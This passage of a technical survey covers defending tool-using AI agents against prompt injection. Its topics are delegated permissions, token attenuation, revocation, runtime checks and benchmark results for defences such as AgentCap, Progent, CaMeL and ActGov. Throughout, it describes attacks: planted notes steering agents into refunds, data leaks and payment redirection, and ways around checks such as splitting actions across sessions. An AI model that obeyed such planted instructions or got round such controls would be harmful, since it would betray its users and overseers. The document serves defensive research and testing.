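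Asking the customer works only if the question is informative and rare. Surapani and colleagues argue that the person should see the operation, its details and the sources that influenced it, not just "Allow this action?" A customer who reads "Refund order 1043 ($120), prompted by a packing note from the seller" has a fair chance of noticing the attack. If the requests come too often, people approve them mechanically or choose "remember my approval", which turns a temporary permission into a standing one. Surapani and colleagues would therefore ask again only before high-risk actions, such as payments, deletions, messages to outsiders and changes to permissions.

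Permissions also have to end at the right time. If a refund takes ten minutes, a token that lasts an hour stays valid for 50 minutes after the refund is finished. A five-minute token may expire while the customer is still looking for a photograph of the broken headphones. The shop can tie the grant to the task as well as to a time limit, so that it ends when the refund succeeds, when the customer closes the chat, or after an hour, whichever comes first.

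## What happens to permissions when one agent delegates to another?

A larger shop might split its customer service among several agents. A coordinating agent talks to the customer and hands the payment to a refund agent, so the refund service receives a request from an agent the customer never dealt with. Surapani and colleagues describe how information gets lost along the way. The coordinating agent summarises the task, and the refund agent gets only part of it. The refund agent may then call the refund service with a credential that identifies the program it runs in but not the customer. Without the customer's identity, the service can't work out which rights the customer and the agent both have.

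### Narrowing at every step

Attenuation is the rule that an agent may pass on some or all of its authority but never more than it has. For example, if a customer asks for a refund on broken headphones, the agent handling the request can authorize a second agent to issue the refund only if it has that authority itself.

| | Customer | Coordinating agent | Refund agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tools | Look up orders, refunds, exchanges, change address | Look up orders, refunds, exchanges | Look up orders, refunds |
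| Customer data | All of customer 318's account | Orders 1042 and 1043 | Order 1042 |
| Largest refund | $500 | $120 | $50 |
| Expiry | 3:00 pm | 2:30 pm | 2:05 pm |

Let *A*₀ be the set of actions open to the customer and *A*ᵢ the set open to the *i*-th agent in the chain. Attenuation requires *A*ᵢ ⊆ *A*ᵢ₋₁ at every step. Because a subset of a subset is also a subset of the original set, every *A*ᵢ lies within *A*₀, so no chain, however long, can widen the customer's authority. The same proof covers limits on amounts and times, because a tighter limit allows a subset of the same actions. For example, every refund allowed under a $50 limit is also allowed under a $120 limit.

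An attacker who takes over the refund agent can therefore get at most $50 per refund, on order 1042, until 2:05. The agent can't give a third agent the right to refund $120 on order 1043, because it doesn't have that right itself. But the proof covers one action at a time, so two agents that can each refund $50 could still refund the headphones twice unless they draw on a shared total.

Something other than the agents has to compare the permission sets, and common systems often don't do this. *Bounded Agents* (Muruaga, 2026) points out that the standard token exchange can record who delegated to whom but doesn't narrow permissions at each step. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (Tallam, 2026) proposes extending the overlap rule to the whole chain, so that an agent has only the unexpired permissions that every step includes. Surapani and colleagues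 found that the few early papers on chains of agents agree on narrowing permissions at each step, but they describe this agreement as a shared intuition and not yet a consensus.

### Macaroons

A token can enforce attenuation even if the shop trusts none of the agents that carry it. Birgisson, Politz and colleagues (2014), in *Macaroons*, built such a token from HMAC, a function that turns a secret key and a message into a short code. Nobody can compute the code without the key or work back from the code to the key. For the refund on order 1042, the chain of codes could be:

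```
s0 = HMAC(K,  token number)
s1 = HMAC(s0, "customer 318, amount <= 120")
s2 = HMAC(s1, "order 1042, amount <= 50")
```

Only the refund service has *K*. The coordinating agent's macaroon contains the token number, the first condition and the code *s*1. To delegate, the agent's software adds the second condition, uses *s*1 as the key to compute *s*2, and passes on everything except *s*1. It doesn't have to contact the refund service. When the refund agent presents the macaroon, the service recomputes the chain from *K*, compares the result with *s*2, and checks every condition against the request.

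If the refund agent deletes the second condition, it needs *s*1 to make the macaroon valid again, and it can't recover *s*1 from *s*2. If it changes 50 to 5000, the service computes a different code and rejects the macaroon. It can add a condition, such as "amount <= 5000", but this doesn't raise the limit because all the conditions must hold. A condition can also require fresh proof from a third party, such as confirmation from the login service that the customer is still logged in.

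Macaroons set a maximum, but they don't require an agent to narrow the token before passing it on. A misled coordinating agent could pass on its own macaroon unchanged, and the refund agent would then have the $120 limit. Ordinary software, rather than the coordinating agent, should therefore add the conditions. *CAPMAS* (2026) combines macaroons with limits that, like PAuth's, come from the user's ordinary-language request.

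A macaroon also works for whoever holds it, so a thief can use it within its conditions. *Delegation Without Trust* (2026) describes the usual defence, which is to tie the token to a cryptographic key and require anyone using the token to prove they have that key. Checking a macaroon requires *K*, and anyone who knows *K* can also forge one, so only the issuing service can check it. This suits a refund service that issues its own tokens, but it is awkward if several companies need to verify the same chain.

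### Checking a chain from the last link

Suresh and Gao (2026), in *AGENTCAP*, use digital signatures instead, which a verifier can check without holding a key that could forge them. A policy engine outside the model issues a token for one action on one resource, with an expiry time *e*, a budget of *b* calls and a limit *d* on how many more times agents may pass it on. When an agent delegates, the new token must satisfy

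*a*′ = *a*, *r*′ = *r*, *b*′ ≤ *b*, *e*′ ≤ *e*, *d*′ < *d*,

where *a* is the action, *r* is the resource, and the primes mark the new token. The last condition is strict, so every chain must end. The action and resource have to stay the same, so if the coordinating agent's token covers both orders, AgentCap can't narrow it to order 1042 on delegation. The shop would need to issue a token for order 1042 in the first place.

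Suppose the refund agent presents a token that it received from the coordinating agent. The gateway starts from this last link and works back:

1. It checks that the coordinating agent signed the link, that its limits are no wider than those recorded for the parent token, and that nobody has revoked it.
2. It repeats these checks for each earlier link.
3. It checks that the policy engine signed the original token and hasn't revoked it.

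The gateway refuses the call if any check fails. It repeats the checks for each call because someone may have revoked a link in the chain since the last one. It also confirms that the token belongs to the agent presenting it, matches the requested action and has calls left. Checking a three-level chain took about 0.15 milliseconds.

Suresh and Gao tested AgentCap on the 949 attacks in AgentDojo and the 1,054 in InjecAgent, another prompt injection benchmark. They wrote the policies from descriptions of the tools and tasks and didn't change them after seeing the results.

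| Benchmark and model | Successful attacks without AgentCap | With AgentCap | Change in tasks completed when not under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, GPT-4o | 45.6% | 5.1% | −3.1 points |
| AgentDojo, GPT-5.4 | 33.2% | 0% | −7.2 points |
| InjecAgent, GPT-4o | 23.2% | 8.6% | −11.7 points |
| InjecAgent, GPT-5.4 | 12.0% | 0% | −5.9 points |

Each figure comes from a single run. Both benchmarks test agents working alone, so the figures provide little evidence about delegation. The protection came from AgentCap's checks on individual calls, such as refusing a payment whose recipient appears only in untrusted text. The direct tests of delegation were much smaller. In controlled scenarios, AgentCap rejected all nine attempts to widen delegated authority or reuse it in another session.

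### Purpose, data and destination

Narrower limits on tools and amounts may not protect confidential information. *DelegateGuard* (Tran-Truong, Vo and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who wants a summary of a confidential contract. The coordinating agent reads the contract and delegates the formatting to a second agent. The contract contains a hidden instruction to send the restrictive clauses to an outside web address. The second agent needs the clauses and has to send its work somewhere, so a rule that merely allows it to "read and send" would also allow it to leak them.

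DelegateGuard adds three things to each grant: a purpose, the labels of the data the agent may handle, and the destinations it may send data to. The formatting agent's purpose is "contract.summarize/format", which falls within the coordinating agent's "contract.summarize". The formatting agent may handle data labelled "contract.confidential" and send it only to the user. DelegateGuard blocks the outside address because it isn't among the permitted destinations, and the formatting agent can't give a helper permission to use it either. The software that connects the agents to each data source should attach the labels, since a misled agent could otherwise describe confidential clauses as unlabelled text.

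Tran-Truong and colleagues built 45 attacks by combining five office workflows, three places to plant an instruction (a tool's output, shared memory or another agent's message) and three goals (sending data out, widening authority, or acting after the user has cancelled). They paired each attack with a harmless version of the task, so that a monitor that blocked everything would fail. When they submitted the forbidden requests directly, DelegateGuard refused all 45 and allowed all 45 harmless ones, which mainly confirms that the code follows its rules.

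A more realistic test used Qwen2.5-7B, a small model from 2024, in agents that exchanged messages and could try again after a refusal. DelegateGuard reduced the number of attacked runs that leaked data from 38 of 45 to nine, and the agents still completed all 45 harmless tasks.

All nine leaks came from the workflow for reviewing code, where the agent's job was to post comments that outsiders could read. Tran-Truong and colleagues prove that a monitor of this kind can't prevent such leaks. DelegateGuard checks the agent, purpose, labels, operation and destination, but not the content. If it permits a harmless comment, it must also permit one that matches on all five but contains a secret. In another test, a filter that searched outgoing text for the secret stopped every leak, but it also blocked four of five legitimate tasks.

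A plain list of permitted destinations did as well as DelegateGuard in some tests of leaks. In ten other cases, agents either acted after a cancellation or sent the wrong data to a permitted destination. The list allowed all ten actions and DelegateGuard refused them. Attenuation only keeps later agents within the first grant, so that grant also matters a great deal. When Tran-Truong and colleagues added one unnecessary outside address to it, 30 of the 45 attacks succeeded.

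### Two harmless permissions

An agent that may both read customers' confidential files and send email can leak a file. Splitting those permissions between two agents satisfies attenuation, because each has less authority than the coordinating agent, but it doesn't prevent leaks. The agent that reads a file can pass it to the one that sends email.

Muruaga's system therefore keeps a list *X* of forbidden pairs of actions alongside the permissions. When two sets of limits combine, the permissions overlap as before but the prohibitions add up:

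(*R*₁ ∩ *R*₂, *A*₁ ∩ *A*₂, *D*₁ ∩ *D*₂, *X*₁ ∪ *X*₂),

where *R* is the set of permitted resources, *A* the permitted types of action and *D* the permitted classes of data. An agent further down the chain can receive new prohibitions but can't remove old ones.

Software outside the model records each type of action that any agent in the chain has taken during the session. Before allowing a new action, the software checks whether it would complete a pair on a list of forbidden pairs. If (read confidential file, send outside email) is on the list and one agent has already read a confidential file, the software refuses the email, whichever agent proposes it.

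Muruaga proves that this prevents every prohibited outcome that requires both actions in a listed pair. The agents would have to take one of the two actions first. That action would already be in the record when the software checked the second, so the software would refuse the second.

The proof requires the list to include at least one necessary pair for every outcome the shop wants to prevent, and to stay the same throughout the session. The software must also classify tools correctly and check actions one at a time, to avoid the kind of race in which two agents overspend a shared budget. In one benchmark, two data-export tools got through because they were labeled "write" instead of "send".

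Muruaga assumed that the model would go along with all 544 of InjecAgent's attempts to steal data. None succeeded with the full list in place, but 39.9% did when one pair was missing. The list was much less effective against the 510 attacks that aimed to cause harm directly, of which 60.4% succeeded because one permitted action was enough to do the damage.

An attacker can also take a longer route, such as reading a file, copying it into a shared document and sending that document to a colleague. Rules that forbid pairs of actions may not catch this, so Muruaga adds forbidden sequences of three or more actions. An attacker can still get around these by starting a new session between reading and sending, because the record covers only one session.

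Muruaga's full set of checks also hinders legitimate work. On AgentDojo, it cut the share of tasks that agents completed by 8.6 percentage points when a simulated person could approve high-impact actions, and by 13.9 points when nobody could. The rule about pairs ignores what the email contains, so an agent that has read a confidential file can't email a courier about a late parcel, even if the message includes nothing from the file. FORGE, which tracks what each message may depend on, could allow that email if the agent writing it had received nothing derived from the file.

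### Taking permission back

Suppose the shop discovers at 2:03 that someone has hijacked the coordinating agent. The shop can cancel the task, shut down the agent's program and revoke its token, but a refund may still go out. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) describes what can still happen after each of these steps.

| Step | What it does | What may still happen |
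|---|---|---|
| Cancel the task | Asks the agents to stop | Work that is already waiting in a queue or with another agent goes ahead |
| Shut down the program | Ends that program | Other agents, timers and services carry on |
| Revoke the token | Blocks new requests that use that token | Tokens derived from it still work, and services finish requests they have already accepted |
| Have the refund service refuse the old grant | Blocks all later payments under that grant | Refunds that the shop has already paid stay paid |

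For the last step, the shop can give each grant a version number. To withdraw a grant, the shop raises the number. The refund service checks the number just before paying and rejects any request with the old one. Zhu and Wang call this a fence. They tested it in a small simulation in which an agent had already scheduled an action when the cancellation came. The action went ahead in both runs that only cancelled the task, and in one run that also stopped the system from issuing new permissions under the old grant. The service rejected the action in both runs with a fence.

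If several services can act on the grant, each needs its own fence, and the shop must account for any actions that went through before the fences were in place. Zhu and Wang's system reports the grant as finished only when it has evidence from every service. If one doesn't respond, the system reports "indeterminate", because a missing response doesn't rule out further actions.

Without a fence, the damage an agent can do after its permission is withdrawn depends on how fast it works. *The Bureaucracy of Speed* (Parakhin, 2026) gives the maximum number of further calls as the agent's speed multiplied by the time its token remains valid. At 100 calls a second, a token with 60 seconds left allows 6,000 calls. Announcing the withdrawal to every service reduces this to 500 if the message takes five seconds to arrive. A token that must be renewed after 50 calls allows at most 50, however fast the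 agent is. Parakhin's simulations matched these figures exactly, which is expected because both rest on the same assumptions. The 50-call limit applies to each token, so ten agents with separate tokens could still make 500 calls between them.

Tokens that agents narrow by themselves are harder to withdraw, because the issuer may not know that the narrower versions exist. Parakhin quotes the OpenID Foundation, a standards body, as calling this problem "largely unsolved". A single refund service that uses macaroons can easily disable a macaroon and every macaroon derived from it by deleting the original's secret key, but this also cuts off agents that did nothing wrong.

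An agent may also receive authority from more than one source. If a billing agent and the coordinating agent both delegate to the refund agent, withdrawing the coordinating agent's grant shouldn't stop the refund agent's work for the billing agent. *VERA* (2026) aims to remove only the authority that depended on the withdrawn grant. Zhu and Wang add that work begun under the withdrawn grant may continue only after the system explicitly moves it to the other grant. Otherwise, the hijacked agent's refund could go through because the refund agent still has some valid authority.

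### When an earlier agent becomes suspect

The shop will often have a warning sign but no proof, for example when a coordinating agent has just read a suspicious note. AgentCap gives each agent a trust score that starts at 0.8 and falls by 30% after every anomaly. Three anomalies lower it to 0.56, then 0.39, then 0.27. The agent loses the right to make changes after the second and all its permissions after the third. A refused request counts as an anomaly, so an honest agent that makes the same mistake three times could also lose its permissions.

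Khan and Syed (2026), in *Agent-ZTA*, propose a way to restrict the agents further down the chain without revoking their tokens. At each request, software outside the model computes

what the agent may do now = its delegated authority ∩ what current conditions allow.

Conditions include the status of earlier agents in the chain. The shop's policy could make refunds, but not order lookups, depend on the coordinating agent's status. While that status is normal, the refund agent can do both. If a monitor marks the coordinating agent as "degraded", the refund agent can still look up order 1042 but can't pay the refund. The software also refuses the refund if the status is missing or out of date. Once the shop clears the coordinating agent, the refund agent can pay refunds again, but never beyond the original grant.

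Warnings can also pass back up the delegation chain. If the refund agent reads a malicious note, the software can put that branch into a "jail" mode with very few permissions and reconsider whatever the coordinating agent does with the refund agent's results. Other customers' conversations continue as normal.

Khan and Syed work through examples but report no experiments, so nobody yet knows how often these restrictions would stop an attack or delay honest customers. The scheme also relies on a separate monitor to detect problems. If the coordinating agent reads the forged note at 2:01 and the monitor reports it at 2:03, the software can block the next refund but can't recover one the shop paid at 2:02.

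## What do tests show about benefits and costs?

A test of a boundary has to measure both how many harmful actions the boundary stops and how much legitimate work the agent still completes, because a refund service that refused every request would stop every attack but be useless. It should also measure delay and count false refusals, since completion figures count a deserved refund as a success even if the customer gets it only on the third attempt. Testers should compare each result with the same agent's result on the same tasks without the boundary.

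Most published tests report the attack success rate, which is the share of attacks that achieve the attacker's goal, and the completion rate, which is the share of tasks that the agent finishes correctly.

### AgentDojo and τ²-bench

*AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) simulates an office workspace, the messaging service Slack, a travel agency and a bank. An agent gets one of 97 tasks, such as paying a bill saved in a file, and calls tools that read and change the simulated data. In the security tests, some text the tools return also contains an attacker's instruction, for example to send money to the attacker's account. The first version had 629 combinations of a task and an attack, and later versions have more.

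After each run, ordinary code checks the simulated data to determine whether the agent finished the task and whether the attacker succeeded. Debenedetti and colleagues chose not to use a language model as the judge, because an instruction that fools the agent might fool the judge too.

*τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) is closer to the shop's situation. The agent works in customer service for an airline, a shop or a phone company. It has a written policy, a set of tools and a database, and a second language model plays the customer. An airline or retail run succeeds only if the database ends up in the right state. Some customers ask for things the policy forbids, and some lie to get them, but nobody hides instructions in the data. The simulated customer is unreliable. Barres and colleagues measured an error rate of 40% for it in retail conversations, including 12% with critical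 errors.

### Four checks for an airline agent

τ²-bench's airline tools carry out any well-formed request. The cancellation tool, for instance, confirms that a reservation exists and then cancels it, even if the airline's policy forbids that. The policy is only in the text that the agent has instructions to follow.

*Reason Less, Verify More* (Reddy, Challaram and Basu, 2026) found that this makes many failures silent. With gpt-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from July 2024, 78% of failed runs left the database wrong even though no tool had returned an error. An airline employee reading the log would see an ordinary conversation, possibly ending with the agent reporting that everything was done. Running the agent again doesn't solve the problem, because nothing indicates which runs went wrong.

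Reddy and colleagues added four checks between the agent and the tools. Each is a short function that reads the proposed call and the database, then allows the call or rejects it with a reason. The table shows how often each check rejected a call across their runs, and how often those rejections were correct. They counted a rejection as correct if the benchmark's reference solution also avoids the change the call would have made.

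| Check | What it should block | Rejections | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancellation | Cancelling a booking that is ineligible because of its fare, timing, insurance or flights already flown | 161 | 161 (100%) |
| Read before write | Changing a record that the agent hasn't read in this session | 90 | 70 (78%) |
| Baggage | Charging wrongly for free bags, or removing bags against the policy | 42 | 2 (5%) |
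| Passenger count | Changing the number of passengers on a booking | 9 | 9 (100%) |

The agent attempted each of the 50 airline tasks five times with the checks and five times without. The checks raised its success rate from 29.6% to 42.0%, with a 95% confidence interval for the gain of 4 to 21 percentage points. A repeat with new random seeds and 15 attempts per task found almost the same gain, from 30.8% to 43.1%. The checks also made the agent more consistent, raising the chance that it would succeed at a task five times out of five from 8% to 26%.

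Most of the gain came from the 26 tasks in which a check rejected an action, where success rose from 13.8% to 33.1%. In the other 24 tasks, success rose from 46.7% to 51.7%, which could be chance. Blocking an action can help an agent finish its task. For example, wrongly cancelling a booking ruins the task, but if a check rejects the cancellation, the booking stays intact and the agent knows to try something else.

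With gpt-5.2, OpenAI's leading model in December 2025, success rose from 61.2% to 71.6%. The evidence for this gain is much weaker because the test had only five attempts per task and was not repeated, and the gain's confidence interval starts at 0.4 percentage points. Even this stronger model proposed changes that the checks rejected in 43 of 250 runs. Newer models have since replaced gpt-5.2 and probably need the checks less often.

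### Why one check did nearly all the work

Reddy and colleagues removed five candidate checks one at a time, and only removing the cancellation check lowered the success rate. Whether a booking is eligible for cancellation depends entirely on facts in the database, but a customer can argue about it. In one task, the customer gives a false account to get a forbidden cancellation. Agents with the checks handled this correctly in all 16 attempts, while agents without them succeeded at most once in 16. Reminding the agent of the rule probably wouldn't help, because the agent knows the rule but is wrong about the facts.

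A deterministic rule can be wrong most of the time, as the baggage check was. Of its 42 rejections, 40 blocked a change that the reference solution makes, so its precision (the share of rejections that were correct) was 5%. The completion rate alone would have hidden this, because the cancellation check's gains outweighed the baggage check's losses. An organization that installs several rules at once should therefore count correct and false refusals separately for each rule.

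A correct refusal doesn't ensure a good outcome either. In one task, a check repeatedly blocked the agent, which found no permitted alternative and failed all five attempts.

Retail serves as a comparison because τ²-bench's retail tools already enforce many of their own rules. For example, the cancellation tool returns an error unless the order is still pending. With extra checks, the success rate on eight retail tasks fell from 62.5% to 57.8%, a difference that could be due to chance. Much of the drop came from a bug that blocked corrected requests the tool would have accepted. The shop's refund service already compares each refund with the price, so repeating that comparison at a gateway would add little benefit and could introduce bugs.

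The same checks added 12.4 points across all 50 airline tasks, but 30 points on eight tasks selected because they were rich in policy violations. The 12.4-point gain may itself be somewhat too high, because Reddy and colleagues tested the checks on tasks they had available while developing them, and the repeat used the same tasks with new seeds. They also didn't test whether stating the four rules more forcefully in the prompt would have achieved some of the same gain. AGENT-C, which enforced rules on similar tasks with stronger models, raised the share of tasks completed within the rules by only 3 to 5 points.

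### Progent: rules written for each task

The airline checks are the same for every customer. In *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025), a language model instead writes new rules for each task, based on the user's request and the list of tools. It writes them before the agent has read anything an attacker could have written. If a customer asked for a refund on order 1042, the rules might allow the agent to look up and refund that order. Ordinary code then blocks any tool call that no rule allows.

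The agent may learn something during the task that calls for different rules, so the model can propose an update. Let *A*(*P*) be the set of tool calls that the current policy *P* allows, and *P*′ the proposed policy. A solver determines whether

*A*(*P*′) ⊆ *A*(*P*).

If this holds, the update only removes permissions and takes effect automatically. Otherwise it needs approval. For example, after looking up the order, the model could limit the refund to $50 without approval. If a planted note caused it to add a refund on order 1043, the solver would detect the extra permission and Progent would require approval.

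Progent cut the attack success rate on AgentDojo from 39.9% to 1.0% with a version of GPT-4o from August 2024, and the agent completed about as many tasks as before. With Claude Sonnet 4, from May 2025, the attack success rate fell from 6.8% to 0.5%.

These figures don't measure Progent's guarantee, because Shi and colleagues simulated a careless user with software that approved every request for more permissions, so the rules could grow without limit. The low attack rate therefore reflects how well the language model chose the rules. When the initial rules stayed unchanged throughout the task, 2.5% of attacks succeeded. When a security-conscious person reviewed the initial rules and every expansion, no attack succeeded. Only 6% of updates were expansions, so reviews of them would be fairly rare on tasks like these.

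AgentDojo's tasks suit this method because the user's request usually shows which steps the agent will need. *AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) counts only six of the 97 tasks as requiring the agent to change its plan after reading something. It introduces 60 harder tasks involving shopping, software projects and everyday errands, all of which require replanning. The data in these tasks also contains legitimate instructions, such as a checkout page's instruction to log in first.

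With GPT-4o, Progent cut attack success on these tasks from 38% to 2%, but also cut task completion from 53% to 7%. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, a 2025 model, completion fell from 52% to 25%. Li and colleagues explain that the policy model had trouble choosing permissions from a larger set of tools, and its mistakes accumulated until Progent blocked nearly every tool the agent needed.

### CaMeL: a program fixed in advance

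CaMeL, which two of AgentDojo's designers published with other researchers in 2025, restricts the agent more tightly. It turns the user's request into a program before the agent reads any untrusted data. For a refund, the program could be:

```
order = look_up("1042")
refund("1042", order.price)
```

An interpreter runs these steps in order and controls where each piece of data may go. The program is already written when the interpreter reads the order record, so a forged note there can't add a step. Legitimate messages can't add steps either, which is a problem if a customer writes "please do whatever the courier's email says", because the program can't be written without first reading the email.

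Li and colleagues tested CaMeL on AgentDyn's tasks. With every model they tried, it stopped every attack but completed none of the tasks.

Results on AgentDojo are less consistent. Li and colleagues describe CaMeL as allowing almost no successful attacks there while keeping task completion high. In *AutoDojo*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) found that CaMeL was the most effective of the ten defences they tested, but it also reduced task completion the most on four of five models. Progent reduced task completion by at most 7 points in the same study.

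### ActGov: rules checked before deployment

*ActGov* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) writes the rules before the agent starts work. A language model drafts them from descriptions of the tools, examples of normal tasks and records of successful attacks. A solver searches for any combination of facts in which the rules would violate a stated safety property, and the model revises the rules until the solver finds none. In the main tests, GPT-5.5 drafted the rules over ten rounds with human review.

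When the agent proposes an action, ActGov fills in a fixed list of facts about it, such as whether the recipient is outside the organisation and where each argument came from. Ordinary code then applies the rules to those facts. Software reads some facts directly from the call, but a language model supplies others by choosing from a fixed set of answers. The decision is therefore deterministic only once the facts are filled in. If the model wrongly records that an address came from the user, the rules may allow an email they should block.

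Zhang and colleagues built rules from half of each benchmark's attack cases, tested them on the other half, and reran Progent and CaMeL for comparison. These are their results with DeepSeek-v4-pro, a 2026 model. Completion rates are for tasks without an attack.

| Defence | AgentDojo: attacks that succeeded | AgentDojo: tasks completed | AgentDyn: attacks that succeeded | AgentDyn: tasks completed |
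|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.1% | 87.8% | 8.6% | 76.7% |
| ActGov | 0% | 75.5% | 0.7% | 60.0% |
| Progent | 0.8% | 81.6% | 1.4% | 21.7% |
| CaMeL | 0% | 20.4% | 0% | 0% |

ActGov did much better than the others on AgentDyn, and with Qwen3.6-flash, another 2026 model, it didn't reduce task completion. On AgentDojo, Progent completed more tasks than ActGov with DeepSeek but fewer with the other three models. CaMeL's low score on AgentDojo may be partly due to changes that Zhang and colleagues made to fit it into their test. ActGov is also their own system, and it was the only one whose rules they adjusted to the benchmarks.

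Without that adjustment, agents completed far fewer tasks. When Zhang and colleagues applied the rules built for AgentDojo to AgentDyn, attacks still failed, but task completion fell from 60% to 10%. When they applied AgentDyn's rules to AgentDojo, completion fell from 75.5% to 22.4%. A shop couldn't expect rules developed for someone else's agent to work well on its own refunds, and each new tool might require another round of examples and review.

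### Is the protection worth the lost work?

Attack success rates from the four studies aren't comparable enough to rank the systems. Progent's 1.0% and ActGov's 0.7% come from different tasks and models, and attacks on undefended agents succeeded 3% to 40% of the time, depending on the study. In tests described earlier, FORGE and AgentCap also cut attack success on AgentDojo to below 1% with at least one model, but task completion fell by 21 and 7 points respectively.

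The drawbacks follow a clearer pattern. The airline checks interfere only when the agent proposes one of a few forbidden changes. Progent, CaMeL and ActGov block whatever falls outside the permissions for the task. This protects against attacks that nobody foresaw, but it also means that they wrongly refuse any legitimate step the rules don't cover.

Whether the trade is worthwhile depends on how common and how expensive attacks are. Suppose one request in 1,000 contains an attack, and an employee finishes each task the agent can't, for $5. With the AgentDyn figures for DeepSeek, ActGov would leave employees about 167 more tasks per 1,000 requests, costing $835, and prevent about 0.08 successful attacks. It would pay for itself only if a successful attack cost more than about $10,600. The shop's refund cap already limits a bad refund to $500, so ActGov would cost more than it saves if it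 protected only refunds. It could easily be worth the cost for an agent that could leak 50,000 customer records.

The possible benefit also shrinks as models improve. If an agent falls for 0.2% of attacks, as Anthropic reported for single attempts against Claude Opus 5, a limit enforced outside the model can lower that rate by at most 0.2 percentage points. The amount of legitimate work blocked may not shrink as quickly, because a wrong rule blocks a good model's actions too.

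Delay depends largely on whether the check uses a language model. The airline checks only read the database and compare values. Progent needs a model to write the rules and sometimes to revise them, and ActGov needs one to supply some of the facts. AgentDojo's standard measures don't include delay, so comparisons based on them omit it.

### Replaying old runs through a monitor

Testing an agent repeatedly is slow and expensive, but researchers can also apply new rules to records of old runs. Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, did this with a monitor, a program that checks a sequence of events against formulas about time. Their five general rules covered deleting things, disabling protections, paying money, sending data out and changing settings. All five had the same form:

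if an action is risky, someone must have approved it earlier.

The monitor flagged 70.1% of the successful attacks in AgentDojo's records of GPT-4o, a model from May 2024. It flagged the harmful last step in 71.8% of STAC's 483 attacks, which are made up of steps that look harmless separately. But it also flagged 29.3% of AgentDojo's ordinary runs. The rules did worst in banking, where they flagged 97.4% of successful attacks and 79.2% of ordinary runs, because the attacker's goal and the customer's request both involve paying money.

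If one run in 1,000 were a successful attack, then at these overall rates about one flag in 420 would mark a real attack. Kekatos and colleagues therefore consider the general rules suitable for choosing runs for human review, but not for blocking actions automatically.

Much of the imprecision comes from the records. AgentDojo gives the agent one message from the user and then lets it work alone, so none of the 6,899 runs contained an approval. The monitor therefore treated every payment as unapproved, and a simple list of risky tools would have flagged the same runs. The records also have no timestamps, so nobody can use them to test a rule such as "the approval must be less than 24 hours old".

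The older τ-bench, the source of τ²-bench's airline and retail tasks, has no planted attacks, but its simulated customers answer the agent. In 52.5% of its 1,980 recorded conversations, the customer gave permission before the agent changed anything. A benchmark that combined such conversations with AgentDojo's attacks could test approval rules properly. Kekatos and colleagues also propose that benchmarks record 12 facts about each event, including its time, any approval, and the state of the system before and after.

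Where the records had enough detail, a more specific rule worked better. In banking, a rule against all unapproved payments flagged 44% of ordinary runs and detected 79% of successful attacks. A rule against paying anyone who hadn't appeared in earlier account data flagged only 24% of ordinary runs and still detected 70% of successful attacks. But a single planted line that resembled an account record could defeat the second rule in 94% of the runs it had flagged. Kekatos and colleagues fixed this by accepting only the results of lookups that the agent had actually made. The weak and repaired versions scored the same on the original records because those records didn't include this attack.

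### A guarantee and a score

The refund service's guarantee holds for every input, including attacks that nobody has invented yet, but it covers only the size of refunds. A benchmark score can reflect any kind of failure that the test detects. However, because the score is an average over cases that somebody chose, it doesn't guarantee the result in the next case.

A system with a sound guarantee can therefore still score poorly. The airline's cancellation check blocks every cancellation that its rule identifies as forbidden, yet the agent with all four checks still failed 58% of its attempts. The guarantee also depends on conditions that a test may not cover. For example, Reddy and colleagues' program allows the action if one of these checks crashes.

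No attack in the AgentDojo benchmark succeeded against ActGov, but this doesn't guarantee that none could. ActGov's solver verified only how the rules treat the listed facts. It couldn't verify that a language model would fill in those facts correctly when reading an attacker's text.

### From the test to the shop

Debenedetti and colleagues warned that it is very easy to build a defence that stops any particular attack, so they designed AgentDojo to let researchers add new attacks. Many tests still use its standard attack text. Ma and colleagues found that tests with fixed attacks often overstate how well defences work, especially filters. Li and colleagues suspect that developers have trained newer models on the standard attack, which may make those models look safer than they are when tested without a defence.

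Tests with simulated tools miss other problems. No real money moves, and a benchmark that runs one agent at a time can't show whether two agents could both spend the same last $100. The test program also carries out every tool call itself, so the agent has no leftover password or second payment route that would let it bypass the check. A high score therefore doesn't show that a company has connected all its real tools to the check.

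These tests also simplify how people behave. A researcher who reviews a few permission requests while expecting attacks is likely to be more careful than a customer in a hurry to get a refund. Simulated customers don't take their business elsewhere after a false refusal.

The shop can fill some of these gaps with its own data. It could log the new rules' decisions for a month without enforcing them, and have employees judge a sample of the refunds the rules would have refused. That would measure false refusals on real orders, but not what the agent or the customer would have done after a refusal. To learn that, the shop would have to enforce the new rules in a random share of conversations, keep the refund cap on in all conversations, and compare completed refunds, losses, complaints and waiting times between the two groups.

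## How can a boundary that works as written still fail?

Suppose a thief who has a customer's password tells the shop's agent that the headphones from order 1042 arrived broken, and asks for a $50 refund on a gift card. The order belongs to the customer's account, and $50 is below the refund cap and no more than the headphones' price. The refund service pays the thief, even though every check worked as its programmer intended.

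### Harm within the limits

The shop could pay refunds only to the original payment method. That would stop the thief, but customers whose cards have expired would need an employee's help. The rule also wouldn't stop a customer from lying about the headphones, because nothing in the shop's database shows whether they work.

A limit can separate a harmful action from a legitimate one only if they differ in something the limit checks. *Ajar* (Sharma, Lin and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from AgentDojo. A user asks an agent to read a landlord's notice and adjust the rent, which means changing scheduled payment 7 to 1,200. An attacker has planted an instruction in the notice to redirect scheduled payment 6 to the attacker's account. Both changes use the same tool, so a rule that permits the tool by name permits both.

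Ordinary tests miss this weakness whenever the agent ignores the planted instruction. Sharma and colleagues therefore presented calls directly to each defence, including calls that no agent had proposed, and recorded which ones it allowed. They weighted each unneeded call by the harm it could do, from 1 for a reversible read to 27 for an irreversible payment. The table compares four of the five defences they tested, all using Claude Sonnet 5, with two simple reference rules. Permission Assistant and the auto mode of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, both have a model judge each call.

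| Rule or defence | Unneeded calls allowed, weighted by harm | Attacks it would allow | Needed calls allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool names only | 35.5% | 99 of 609 | 100% |
| Claude Code's auto mode | 30.1% | 74 of 581 | Not measured |
| Progent | 10.3% | 34 of 609 | 90% |
| CaMeL | 9.0% | 16 of 609 | 70% |
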